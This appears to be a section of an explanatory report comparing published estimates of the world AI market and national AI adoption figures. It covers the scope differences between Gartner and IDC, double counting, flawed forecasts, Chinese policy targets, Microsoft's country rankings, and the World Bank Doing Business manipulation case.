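
Where no government publishes a total for AI, journalists and officials usually take one from a market-research firm. These firms estimate market size, the yearly spending on a category of products, and decide for themselves which products to count. The best known are Gartner and IDC, which advise companies on technology, and the data company Statista. Others sell ready-made studies, called syndicated reports, to anyone. For 2026, their estimates of the world AI market range from $318 billion to $2.7 trillion.

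### The estimates side by side

Gartner's estimate for 2025 comes from its May release (Gartner, 2026), and its estimate for 2026 comes from a November table reproduced in IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026). IDC's total for 2026 is the "enterprise AI spending" figure in *China Is Leading the AI Supercycle* (2026), while its 2025 figure is inferred from an August 2025 forecast. IDC also tracks spending on AI servers and storage separately, in *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026).

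Resellers' summaries give the estimates of The Business Research Company (GII Research's *Artificial Intelligence Global Market Report*) and MarketsandMarkets (GII Korea's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market*). Japan's white paper gives Statista's figure of $244 billion, which the software company Cargoson repeats on its blog.

| Publisher | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
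| Gartner | 1,765 | 2,746 | Chips, servers, cloud, AI phones and PCs, software, models, services |
| IDC, all AI | 417 | 940 | Applications, infrastructure, IT and business services |
| MarketsandMarkets | – | 602 | Hardware, software, services |
| IDC, infrastructure | 318 | 497 | Servers and storage |
| The Business Research Company | 245 | 318 | "Artificial intelligence market" |
| Statista | 244 | – | "AI market" |

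Gartner and IDC give similar figures for total IT spending. In July 2026 Gartner put 2025 spending at $5.577 trillion, including $1.296 trillion on communications services. Excluding those services leaves $4.281 trillion, less than 1% above the $4.25 trillion that Minton (2025) gives for IDC, which leaves out telecoms. For AI, however, Gartner's 2026 total is almost three times IDC's. Both firms can evidently measure global spending on computers and software, so most of their disagreement must be about which part of that spending to count as AI.

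### Two ways to build a total

Analysts can estimate market size by adding up suppliers' revenue. *2018 年全球人工智能市场份额* (Jyoti, Rutten and colleagues, 2019), an IDC extract prepared for IBM, lists suppliers' AI revenue for 2018, starting with IBM at $2.6 billion and Dell at $1.9 billion. The eight named suppliers account for 37.5% of the world total of $28.1 billion. The rest, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are combined in a single line.

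The estimated market size depends on which products are counted. Jyoti and colleagues count an application only if AI is central to what it does. They exclude ordinary software with some AI built in, although they estimate that it brought in about 25% of all software revenue that year. If world software sales were $400 billion, including it would have added about $100 billion to a market of $28 billion.

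The alternative is to multiply a broader total by an assumed share, much as CCID does with its coefficients:

AI market = total spending on the category × share that counts as AI

Gartner estimates world software spending at $1,271 billion for 2025, so every ten percentage points of that spending counted as AI add $127 billion to the estimated AI market. That share usually comes from a survey or an analyst's judgement. Gartner says its IT forecasts rely heavily on the sales of more than a thousand vendors, but an analyst who adds up vendors' sales still has to assume what share is AI at each firm that also sells other products.

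Here too, AI spending can appear to grow because a larger share of existing spending is counted as AI. Gartner's AI software figures, $283 billion for 2025 and $453 billion for 2026, make up 22% and 31% of its totals for all software. If both tables define software the same way, AI accounts for 86% of the growth in software spending, and spending on all other software grows by less than 3%. Some of the AI growth is surely relabelling. In January 2026, Gartner expected businesses to get AI mostly from their existing software suppliers (Gartner (2026)). When a supplier adds an AI assistant to its accounting program and the customer renews at the same price, the sale can move from the non-AI category to the AI category.

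### How much scope explains

Gartner's September 2025 release has the most detailed breakdown (Gartner (2025)), and removing its categories one by one changes the 2025 total a hundredfold.

| AI spending in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| All categories | 1,479 |
| Without AI phones and PCs | 1,090 |
| Also without AI chips | 881 |
| Also without AI servers and rented cloud capacity | 595 |
| Also without services | 312 |
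| Generative AI models only | 14 |

The phones and PCs come to $389 billion, almost half of what the world spent on all devices, so Gartner must be counting their full price. *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner’s AI Spending Forecast* (2025), from the technology site The Next Platform, predicts that every personal device will eventually have an AI processor. The category would then be the same as the device market.

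Most of the gap between Gartner's and IDC's estimates comes from differences in scope. Gartner's September release put the 2026 total at $2,023 billion, 2.2 times IDC's $940 billion. IDC's stated scope does not mention phones, PCs or separate chip sales. Without those items, Gartner's figure is $1,217 billion, or 1.3 times IDC's.

The lowest estimates for 2025, Statista's $244 billion and The Business Research Company's $245 billion, cannot cover all of AI. Both are below IDC's $318 billion for servers and storage alone, and below Gartner's $312 billion for software and models. They could be estimates of the software market under a narrow definition.

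MarketsandMarkets' estimate of $602 billion is harder to explain, because its report has chapters on hardware, software and services, much like IDC's scope. If IDC's figure of $497 billion for hardware in 2026 is right, only $105 billion of that total is left for software and services together, while Gartner counts $458 billion for software alone. Two publishers can therefore use "hardware", "software" and "services" for very different sets of products.

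The name of Gartner's narrowest category is also misleading. In November Gartner put 2026 spending on generative AI models at $28 billion, less than OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion. Even allowing for OpenAI's growth during the year, spending on all developers' models should be larger than one developer's sales. Gartner probably counts most chatbot subscriptions as software, and The Next Platform suspects that it counts the fees software companies pay for model access as services.

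Definitions also change between releases. In September 2025 Gartner estimated 2025 AI spending at $1.48 trillion, and four months later it raised the estimate to $1.76 trillion. More than half of the increase came from services, which went from $283 billion to $439 billion. Customers did not spend an extra $156 billion on AI services in the last months of the year, so Gartner must have changed what it counts as AI services or found spending it had missed.

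### Counting the same dollar again

Gartner's spending forecast lists servers and chips separately and adds them together, although the price of a server includes the price of its chips. The Next Platform asked John-David Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, what the chip category meant. He called the total "a spending forecast, not a value-add projection" and said it represented what semiconductor companies and server companies each make in a year. The more natural reading of his answer is that the two categories overlap, because when a chip company sells to a server maker, both earn revenue from the same chip. The Next Platform took him to mean that they do not overlap.

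Each further sale included in a total counts earlier costs again, as happens in CAICT's total. Suppose a chip sells for $70 and the server containing it for $100. A cloud company buys the server and rents it to a software firm for $150 over the server's life. The software firm uses it to run an AI assistant, which it sells to consumers for $200. Adding every sale gives $520, although consumers paid only $200. GDP would include $300, because national accountants treat the server as an investment and add it to what consumers buy.

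In practice the cloud step is small. Gartner forecasts $42 billion of spending on rented AI capacity in 2026 (Gartner), compared with $528 billion on AI servers (Gartner). Lovelock says this is because the big cloud companies mostly run their own products on their servers. Gartner doesn't track that internal use, but it counts Microsoft's revenue from its Copilot assistant under software.

The September table gives an upper limit for the double counting. If all the chips, rented capacity and models reappear in the price of something else, $242 billion of the 2025 total, or 16%, is double-counted. If the price of software and services also covers the servers, that rises to $509 billion, or 34%. Phones and PCs make up 26% of the total. An estimate of what users pay for AI should exclude both the double counting and the phones and PCs.

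### National figures cut from a world total

A publisher that has a world total but no sales data for a country such as Morocco can still produce a Moroccan figure by dividing the total among countries in proportion to their GDP or IT spending. If the world market is $245 billion, a country with 0.5% of world GDP gets $1.2 billion, even if it uses no AI at all. When the total is divided by GDP, ranking countries by market size is the same as ranking them by GDP, and each country's growth rate is the world growth rate.

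Splitting a world spending total among countries by GDP can give figures that are far off. World spending on AI servers and storage was $89.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP and China about a sixth, so a split by GDP would give them roughly $22 billion and $15 billion. IDC's server tracker, which reports spending by region, recorded $67.9 billion for the United States and $7.8 billion for China.

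Readers can test a set of national figures by dividing each one by the country's GDP, and separately by its IT spending. If either ratio is the same for Germany, Nigeria and Vietnam, the publisher has split a larger total by formula and has not measured the market in any of them. Small adjustments, such as a higher weight for rich countries, make this harder to spot but add no data.

Regional figures from reputable firms need care too, because the firm may have revised the world total behind them. In April 2026, IDC forecast European AI spending of $290 billion by 2029. That is 23% of the world total IDC had forecast for 2029 in August 2025, but 14% of the total it published in May 2026.

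### Compound growth and one old forecast

Forecasters usually take a starting value and apply a constant growth rate:

size after n years = starting size × (1 + growth rate)<sup>n</sup>

Statista's forecast, as Cargoson reports it, implies growth of 27.7% a year, and IDC's August 2025 forecast assumes 31.9%. Starting from $245 billion in 2025, the lower rate gives $2.8 trillion in 2035 and the higher one $3.9 trillion. The gap of about four percentage points a year is too small to detect in estimates this rough, but it produces a difference of $1.1 trillion after ten years.

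Errors in the starting value also carry over in full to the forecast. TechnologyChecker's *AI Market Size Statistics 2026* attributes a forecast of $4.8 trillion for 2033 to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Reaching that figure from $245 billion in 2025 would take growth of 45% a year, but reaching it from Gartner's $1,765 billion would take only 13%. A reader who doesn't know the starting value can't tell whether the forecast is very optimistic or quite cautious.

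Some published growth rates fail simple arithmetic checks. IDC forecasts that China's spending on embodied intelligence, meaning robots and similar machines, will grow from $1.4 billion to $77 billion in five years, at 94% a year. At that rate, spending would reach $38 billion after five years and take a sixth to get near $77 billion. IDC also forecasts that China's market in rented access to models will grow 1,154.9% a year from 2024 to 2030, which would multiply it almost four million times.

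IDC's 2024 forecast of AI spending was far too low. In August 2024 it predicted that spending would grow by 29% a year to reach $632 billion in 2028 (IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024)). That implies about $228 billion for 2024 and $294 billion for 2025, an increase of $66 billion. Spending on AI servers and storage alone then rose by $165 billion in 2025, to $318 billion. Different definitions don't explain the gap, since IDC's hardware category is only part of what the forecast covered.

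Definitions played a role in IDC's later revisions. A year after IDC forecast $632 billion for 2028, its *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025) predicted $1.3 trillion for 2029. *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元* (孙, 2025) gives the new forecast's starting point as $315.9 billion for 2024, 38% more than the old forecast implied for that year, which had already ended. By May 2026 IDC expected $2.1 trillion for 2029. Its successive forecasts for 2028 are $632 billion, about $960 billion and about $1.6 trillion, and its estimate for 2026 is already higher than the original figure for 2028.

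Gartner also underestimated hardware spending. Its forecast of 2026 spending on AI servers rose from $330 billion in September 2025 to $528 billion in November 2026. Gartner attributes part of the expected growth to rising memory prices, so spending on servers has grown faster than the number of servers.

The forecasts for 2030 are no closer together. Software Strategies Blog, an analyst's personal site, compares 12 firms' figures for the AI build-out and finds a range from IDC's $1.21 trillion to the bank Citi's $3.8 trillion. It attributes most of the gap to differences in what each firm counts, and notes that every revision in 2026 was upward.

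### From a report seller to an official slide

In an April 2025 slide deck on general-purpose AI, 赛迪智库 (2025), the think tank of the Chinese state institute CCID, puts the world market for large language models at about $1.59 billion, probably for 2023, and credits Business Research Insights, a seller of syndicated reports. It puts the Chinese market on the next slide at 16.5 billion yuan, or about $2.3 billion, for 2024, using a figure from another commercial firm, Frost & Sullivan. CCID also produced the 4.77 trillion yuan total for the "smart economy".

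Earlier, in June 2024, the same think tank wrote in a trade newspaper, 中国电子报 (2024), that China's market for large models was worth $2.1 billion in 2023, 10% of the world's. That implies a world market of $21 billion, about 13 times the figure in the deck. Neither publication defines the market. Gartner's estimates for generative AI models, $5.7 billion in 2024 and $14.2 billion in 2025, suggest that the $21 billion also includes hardware, services or software.

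The Chinese figures are also inconsistent. The newspaper article reports growth of 110% in 2023. Its $2.1 billion and the deck's $2.3 billion would imply growth of about 9% in 2024, when Chinese companies were rapidly releasing models. CAICT, the other institute under the same ministry, counted 31.5 billion yuan for models and frameworks in 2024, almost double the Frost & Sullivan figure.

Officials elsewhere do the same thing, as Japan's communications ministry did with Statista and IDC. The next writer can then cite a ministry or a state institute instead of a report seller, which gives the commercial estimate more authority but no more evidence. Often nobody in the chain could check the definition without paying. IDC's 2025 forecast cost $7,500, according to The Next Platform's *IDC Makes Ebullient AI Spending Forecast Out To 2029* (2025).

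Newspapers add another risk by printing commercial and official totals side by side. 孙's article gives IDC's $315.9 billion for the world in 2024 and CAICT's figure of more than 900 billion yuan for China. The two aren't comparable, because CAICT counts what Chinese companies sell, while IDC counts what buyers worldwide spend on a narrower list of products. Dividing one by the other would misleadingly make China almost 40% of the world market.

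### What the trackers are good for

The better trackers, such as IDC's for AI servers and storage, cover a physical product with few large suppliers and repeat the same count every quarter. IDC's total of $153 billion for 2024 is plausible. Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $115 billion in almost the same period, and IDC's total would be expected to be higher because a server contains more than its chips and Nvidia is not the only supplier.

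In IDC's tracker, the United States accounted for 75.7% of spending on AI capacity in the first quarter of 2026, China for 8.7% and Western Europe for about 6% ($5.1 billion). American spending was 30% higher than a year earlier and Chinese spending 9% higher. IDC published these figures in July, and for hardware they contradict the title of an article it had published two months earlier, "China Is Leading the AI Supercycle".

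Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States. The American share is smaller than in IDC's data, and the total is twice as large, presumably because Goldman's figure includes buildings and power supply as well as servers. On either measure, the United States spends more than the rest of the world combined.

Server spending is a poor guide to which countries use AI. IDC expects cloud companies and other service providers to account for 80% of infrastructure spending through 2029, and their customers can be in any country. When a French bank uses a model that runs in Virginia, the spending on the server is counted in the United States.

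Trackers also estimate how AI capacity is used. Gartner expects inference, which means running finished models for their users, to account for 55% of spending on rented AI capacity in 2026 and 59% in 2027, with the rest going to training new models. These shares would barely change if Gartner missed a tenth of the market, provided the missing part had a similar split. They exclude the servers that cloud companies use for their own products, which do most of the computing.

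## Who gains from a high or a low number

Most publishers of AI statistics have an interest in the result. Gartner and IDC sell advice to companies that buy and sell AI, Microsoft sells AI itself, and Chinese ministries are accountable for targets that their own institutes help to measure. This is a reason to check their figures, but there is little direct evidence that these interests have changed an AI statistic. The best-documented cases of pressure on international statistics involve GDP and a ranking of business regulations, not AI.

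### Official targets in China

In 2017 China's State Council, the national cabinet, set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. It is unclear what these amounts measure. MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* describes them as output, while Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) describes the 2030 target as annual revenue.

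If the targets refer to sales, China reached the 2030 target five years early, based on CAICT's total of 1.2 trillion yuan. If they refer to value added, the industry was about halfway to the target in 2025, at roughly 0.5 trillion. CCID's 4.77 trillion would be almost five times the target.

Officials therefore gain from using sales, but there is little sign that the target influenced CAICT's figure. Sales were so far above the target that nobody needed to inflate them to meet it. The total for 2024, about 908 billion yuan, was already more than twice the target for 2025. Even without applications, the layer that is hardest to define, the industry had sales of about 584 billion yuan in 2025.

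The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is harder to check. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home products and wearables. The targets don't specify a base, so the rate could be a share of people, firms, devices in use or devices sold.

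The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, points out that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration, and readers have interpreted it differently. The newsletter Geopolitechs expects AI to become a daily necessity for over 70% of people in China, while *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, mentions only smart devices, not agents. A hypothetical town with 1,000 residents and 1,000 phones shows how much the choice of interpretation matters.

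| What officials count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI phones among phones sold this year | 210 of 300 | 70% |
| AI phones among all phones in use | 270 of 1,000 | 27% |
| Residents who own any device on the list | 720 of 1,000 | 72% |
| Residents who used an AI agent last month | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |

China has set more precise AI targets before. Its industry ministry's plan for 2018 to 2020 included concrete metrics for progress, according to Triolo and Kania in *Translation*.

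The 2025 plan may already have influenced what Chinese institutes measure. It calls for rapid growth in the "core industries of the intelligent economy", and CCID's total of 4.77 trillion yuan almost certainly covers the same category, usually translated as the "smart economy". The category comes from a policy document, and CCID chose the coefficients used to calculate the total, though this does not make the total wrong.

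### Rankings as publicity

The United Arab Emirates has publicised its first place in Microsoft's ranking. When its AI User Share passed 70% in the first quarter of 2026, the state news agency WAM credited the country with "something no other country has managed to do", in Sharjah 24's *Microsoft* (2026). In September, *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reported a growing lead over second-placed Singapore, and البيان emphasised the wide margin over the United States. *UAE tops global rankings in AI adoption in the workplace*, by Huda Ata in Gulf News, presented the rate as a measure of use at work, although Microsoft counts everyone aged 15 to 64 who uses generative AI, including students and people without jobs.

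Countries lower in the rankings can usually find a flattering comparison too. The Jordanian government's *Jordan Ranks Third in the Arab World and 29th Globally* reported an AI adoption rate of 27% for the second half of 2025, up from 25.4%. The United States was 24th at the time, only 1.3 percentage points ahead at 28.3%.

Microsoft also benefits from this publicity. In a press release on Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, the head of Microsoft UAE said the 70% milestone belonged to the country and its government. The release also mentions Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment to the Emirates and its plan to train a million people there in AI by 2027. It presents long-term investment as the most effective way to close the gap between rich and poor countries, and Microsoft sells much of what that investment would buy.

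There is no evidence that the Emirati government influenced Microsoft's figure. The World Bank also places the Emirates in the top ten for ChatGPT adoption, according to Ata in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*. So the country is probably among the world's leaders, but its first place depends on Microsoft's method.

A low rank can be just as useful, because ministers can use it to defend spending on AI and companies can use it to argue for lighter rules. In its report on the second half of 2025, Microsoft (2026) described DeepSeek's popularity in Africa as part of a race between the United States and China to promote their national models, an argument that could support government help for American suppliers. The low American rank in the company's data is therefore weaker evidence of Microsoft's impartiality than it first appears.

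Trade media also find bad news useful. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) followed a quarter in which the American rate rose by 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the world. The article, written for the advertising industry, also describes the measure as the number of people who use AI daily, which would be a much smaller group than the one measured.

People with opposite aims can often find an accurate figure that supports their case. A European business group that wants lighter rules can cite the seven-country survey of workers, in which Americans were well ahead. An official defending those rules can cite the surveys of firms, in which Europe was level with or ahead of the United States in 2025.

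### Companies that sell what they measure

Vendors and consultancies can also influence the published evidence by choosing which results to release. Suppose ten vendors each survey a country where the true adoption rate is 50%, with a margin of error of 5 points. The highest of the ten results will on average be about 54%, and the vendor that gets it has the best headline. Such selection can explain a few points, but not the fourfold gap between McKinsey and Eurostat. Differences in respondents and questions are enough to explain that gap.

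Report sellers gain from a large, fast-growing market because it gives more companies a reason to buy their reports. If this motive dominated, their forecasts would usually be too high. But IDC's 2024 forecast was far too low, and both IDC and Gartner have since raised their estimates. The motive could more easily affect the choice of scope, such as whether to count AI phones and PCs at full price, as Gartner does. Gartner may also count them because its customers include companies that make those products.

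### Firms that call themselves AI firms

"AI washing" means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI, usually to attract investors or customers. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a total of $400,000. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for 'AI Washing' Marketing Violations* reports that Delphia paid $225,000 of this for misleading statements made between 2019 and 2023. Delphia had claimed to use machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The SEC's then chair, Gary Gensler, said that both firms had told clients they used AI in ways they did not (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024).

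The alleged gap between claim and practice was much larger at Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to Fortune (2025), US prosecutors alleged in an April 2025 indictment that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors abroad did the work.

False claims like these could put companies with no real AI on the lists used to compile industry statistics. Chinese statisticians search company descriptions for keywords such as "deep learning", and the British study uses company websites, so a firm that describes itself as Delphia did could end up on either list. This would distort company counts more than sales totals, because a small firm adds as much to a count as Nvidia does. If 500 of 5,000 listed companies had no real AI but averaged a tenth of the others' sales, removing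 them would reduce the count by 10% and total sales by about 1%.

AI washing can also raise reported adoption rates, because Nate's customers would have had good reason to tell a survey that they used AI. Firms have less to gain from lying to a statistical office, which does not publish individual answers. The enforcement cases show that false claims occur but not how common they are, and investigators look mainly at statements to investors and clients. The SEC still treated AI washing as an enforcement target in 2025, according to Donahue.

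### How World Bank staff changed a ranking

The World Bank's yearly *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank ended the report in 2021 after an investigation into changes to the data. The law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the investigation, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank employees. It reported its findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

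In October 2017 the draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking did not reflect their reforms, and the Bank needed China's support for a capital increase it was negotiating. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons. Staff also considered using only the better result of Beijing and Shanghai, but applying the same rule to other countries would have raised their ranks too.

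A small group then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. One of the changes gave China more credit for a law on secured loans and affected no other country. China's score rose by almost one point and its rank returned to 78th.

Machen and colleagues attribute the changes to pressure from Kim's staff and from Georgieva and an adviser. They found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes and do not suggest that Chinese officials behaved improperly. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation*.

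In the 2020 edition, staff changed data so that Saudi Arabia overtook Jordan in the list of countries that had improved most. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, partly on matters that the ranking measured. Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can give the impression that countries pay for better ranks. Not all the changes had a financial motive. Staff withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, and the investigators trace this to a senior official who did not believe the reforms were real.

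Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the change to China's data (World Bank, 2021). The World Bank then paused publication, began reviewing late data changes in the last five reports and promised to correct the results of the countries most affected (World Bank, 2020).

Some of these conditions also apply to Microsoft's ranking. The company does business with governments whose countries it ranks, and many countries have similar rates. In the first quarter of 2026 the United States, Denmark, Germany and Poland were all between 31.0% and 31.3%, so a small adjustment could move any of them several places. Some choices in Microsoft's method also mainly affect one country. Adding the chatbot Doubao to the list of tracked services would raise China's rate and hardly any other, much as the credit for the loan law did.

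The main difference is that Microsoft applies one formula to telemetry, whereas the World Bank's staff judged each country's laws separately. Microsoft would find it harder to change one country's figure without leaving a trace in the method, though outsiders could not easily detect such a change because only Microsoft has the data. The *Doing Business* case is a reason to ignore small differences in rank, but pressure on that scale could not explain the 40-point gap between the Emirates and the United States.

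### Reported growth and satellite images

The economist Luis Martinez tested whether governments exaggerate economic growth by comparing their GDP figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Brighter nights usually accompany economic growth, and a government cannot easily falsify them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, found that the same increase in light goes with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and a political freedom index from Freedom House, an American organisation, separates the two groups, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains. In simplified form,

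democracies: reported GDP growth = β × growth in light

autocracies: reported GDP growth = (β + γ) × growth in light

Here β is the normal link between light and GDP, and γ is the extra growth that autocracies report for the same increase in light. If 10% more light normally went with 3% more GDP, but autocracies reported 4.05%, they would be overstating growth by γ/β = 35%, which is Martinez's main estimate. At that rate, true growth of 2% appears as 2.7%, and after ten years the economy would seem to have grown by 31% instead of 22%.

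The result would be misleading if light and GDP were related differently in autocracies for reasons other than manipulation, such as a larger share of heavy industry. Martinez allows for many differences in economic structure and development, and finds a larger gap where governments have stronger reasons to exaggerate or face weaker checks. The exact figure of 35% is less certain, because estimates of manipulation are markedly lower when the link between light and GDP is allowed to vary from country to country. The older satellite data are also imprecise. *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*, by Gibson, Jiang and Zhang, finds that these data made the economic losses from typhoon damage in the Philippines look over 50% larger than newer satellite data did. Such errors would explain Martinez's result only if they differed between autocracies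 and democracies.

Nobody has run a comparable test on AI statistics, and the 35% should not be used to correct them. Even if it applied to CAICT's growth rate for 2025, it would lower that rate by only about a quarter, a much smaller change than switching from CAICT's definition of the industry to CCID's. The estimate also has little bearing on the Emirates' 73.3%, because an American company produced that figure.

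In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can verify, such as foreign trade, and mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption. The ministry's claim that over 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers use AI is easy to inflate because nobody outside the government can check it. CNNIC's figures for growth in AI users are more trustworthy, because a private company's app data show a similar increase. Sales figures for imported chips are more trustworthy still, since the foreign seller has to report its revenue to its own investors.

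### Why interested publishers are still useful

An interested party often has the best data. Only OpenAI knows how many messages its users send, and no neutral organisation measures AI use in 147 economies every quarter. If readers ignored every publisher with something to sell, they would be left mainly with official surveys, which cover poor countries badly and China only through CNNIC.

An interested party's figure is easier to test when the party publishes its method. Because Microsoft published its formula and its list of services, critics could point out that Doubao was missing and calculate how the pull toward the global average affects individual countries. Critics can't test a survey firm's figure in this way if the firm publishes only the result, even if it has no stake in AI.

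Some errors go against the publisher's interest. Microsoft's estimate of the world total is probably too low, although Microsoft sells AI and would gain from a higher one. The US Census Bureau, which does not sell AI, made a larger error until November 2025 because its survey question left out much of firms' AI use.

The clearest documented case of politics changing an AI statistic is also American. An executive order replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the Bureau's survey. The change had little visible effect on the adoption rate, but outsiders could check this only because the Bureau published the new wording.

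### Signs of a checkable figure

Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank write down its procedures, require senior approval for changes of method, keep rankings within the team until they were final, have an outsider audit the results regularly and consider giving researchers the underlying data. They also wanted to keep advisory work away from the people who produced the ranking. Readers of AI statistics can look for signs of most of these safeguards.

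| Sign to look for | Checkable example | Warning example |
|---|---|---|
| A stated base and period | Eurostat: people aged 16 to 74, last three months | The "AI Plus" target of 70%, with no base |
| A method fixed before the result | The Census Bureau's published questions and weights | *Doing Business* 2020: a late change of method that lowered Azerbaijan's score |
| Enough data to repeat the calculation | Microsoft's formula, though without opt-in rates | CCID's coefficients |
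| A second record that someone else keeps | IDC's server spending against Nvidia's accounts | The Chinese ministry's 30% for manufacturers |
| Old results kept and revisions explained | The Census Bureau's separate series for old and new questions | IBM's changing groups of respondents |
| Distance from the people being ranked | Eurostat, which sells nothing to the countries it compares | The World Bank's paid advice to Saudi Arabia |

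The second record is probably the most useful sign, because the others depend on the publisher's honesty. In the *Doing Business* case, the method was public and each altered data point was defensible on its own, so a careful reader of the published report could have missed the change.

These signs show only whether others can find an error, not whether one exists. The old Census Bureau question passed almost all of these tests but still understated adoption for two years. A promotional figure can also be right, as the Emirates' high rate may be.

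If Chinese officials announce in 2027 that they have passed the 70% target in "AI Plus", the figure will mean little unless they also publish what they counted, what total the share is based on, and who collected the data. If they don't specify the total, they could reach the target by counting new phones, even if most people and firms had not yet used an AI agent.

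## Ranking countries and forecasting from sources that disagree

Microsoft's AI User Share for the first half of 2025 puts Denmark, Finland, Poland and Bulgaria within 1.3 percentage points of each other. In the EU's 2025 enterprise survey, firms in Denmark and Finland were more than four times as likely to use AI as firms in Poland and Bulgaria. Anyone who ranks countries or forecasts their progress has to choose between sources that differ this much.

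### One table, three rankings

| | AI User Share, first half of 2025 | People, official surveys, 2025 | Firms, official surveys, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26.6% | 48% | 42.0% |
| Finland | 25.6% | 46% | 37.8% |
| Poland | 26.4% | 23% or more | 8.4% |
| Bulgaria | 25.4% | 23% | 8.5% |
| Romania | 15.3% | 18% | 5.2% |
| United States | 26.3% | – | 17.3% |
| China | 15.4% | 36.5% | – |

The European figures come from Eurostat's two surveys. The American figure is the first BTOS result under the broader question. The Chinese figure is CNNIC's for June 2025, as a share of the whole population. A dash means there is no comparable official figure.

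Eurostat's two surveys use different questions and respondents, yet Denmark and Finland are far ahead of Bulgaria in both, so people in these countries probably use AI at different rates. Microsoft also puts Denmark ahead of Bulgaria, but by 1.2 points, compared with 25 in the household survey.

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical):

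ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries. Burilkov's *GeoTech Tech Uptake Tracker* lists the share of firms using AI in every EU country in 2024, and Misra and colleagues separately estimate AI User Share for 22 of those countries. The squared differences add up to 1,022, so ρ is 0.42. If the two rankings were unrelated, ρ would be at least this far from zero about one time in twenty. France ranks 2nd by AI User Share and 14th by share of firms using AI, Poland 11th and 21st, and Finland 14th and 4th.

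Burilkov's table also has an error. It gives Denmark 23.5%, while the text beside it gives 27.6%, which is close to Eurostat's figure. Both rank Denmark first and Sweden second, but the table puts Luxembourg third and the text puts Belgium third, so the ranks may be slightly wrong too. Some of the disagreement with Microsoft may also be real, because people in a country can take up AI quickly while its firms adopt it slowly.

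The household survey is a fairer comparison because it also counts people. For seven countries near the top or bottom of that survey (Norway, Denmark, Finland, Bulgaria, Italy, Serbia and Romania), the correlation with AI User Share is 0.89. But choosing countries from the two ends of a list raises the correlation. Four of the seven are within 1.3 points of each other in Microsoft's data, and the correlation would fall to 0.75 if small errors reversed their order.

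Microsoft adjusts for low opt-in rates by pulling a country's figure toward the world average, which could explain most of the missing gap between Denmark and Poland. Suppose that 28% of Danish Windows users and 14% of Polish ones visited AI sites, that the world average was also 14%, and that Danes shared their data a fifth as often as the average user. The adjustment would lower the Danish figure to 16.8% and shrink the gap from 14 points to 2.8. If both countries had full access to computers and equal mobile and desktop traffic, their AI User Shares would be 31% for Denmark and 26% for Poland.

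Microsoft's actual gap is only 0.2 points. The adjustment alone could produce a gap that small only if Danes shared their data about 1% as often as the average user, which is hard to believe. Microsoft's scaling for phones could have closed the rest of the gap. In the example, Poland would also reach 31% if its mobile traffic were 1.4 times its desktop traffic.

The adjustment can't explain France's high rank, because a pull toward the world average would lower the French figure. France's 40.9% must come from its Windows users or from the scaling for devices and phones.

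Ranks exaggerate small differences where many countries have similar rates. In the first half of 2025, the countries from 19th to 30th place were within 1.5 points of each other. When the United States rose from 24th to 21st in early 2026, Microsoft wrote that it had "finally started to move up". The United States had passed Denmark, Germany and Poland by gaining 3.0 points while each of them gained 2.5.

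### The United States against Europe

American workers came first in the seven-country survey, but the United States is only 21st in Microsoft's ranking. In *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, Microsoft treats the low rank as fact and looks for reasons. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft put France 16.6 points ahead of the United States, yet France was among the three lowest in the worker survey.

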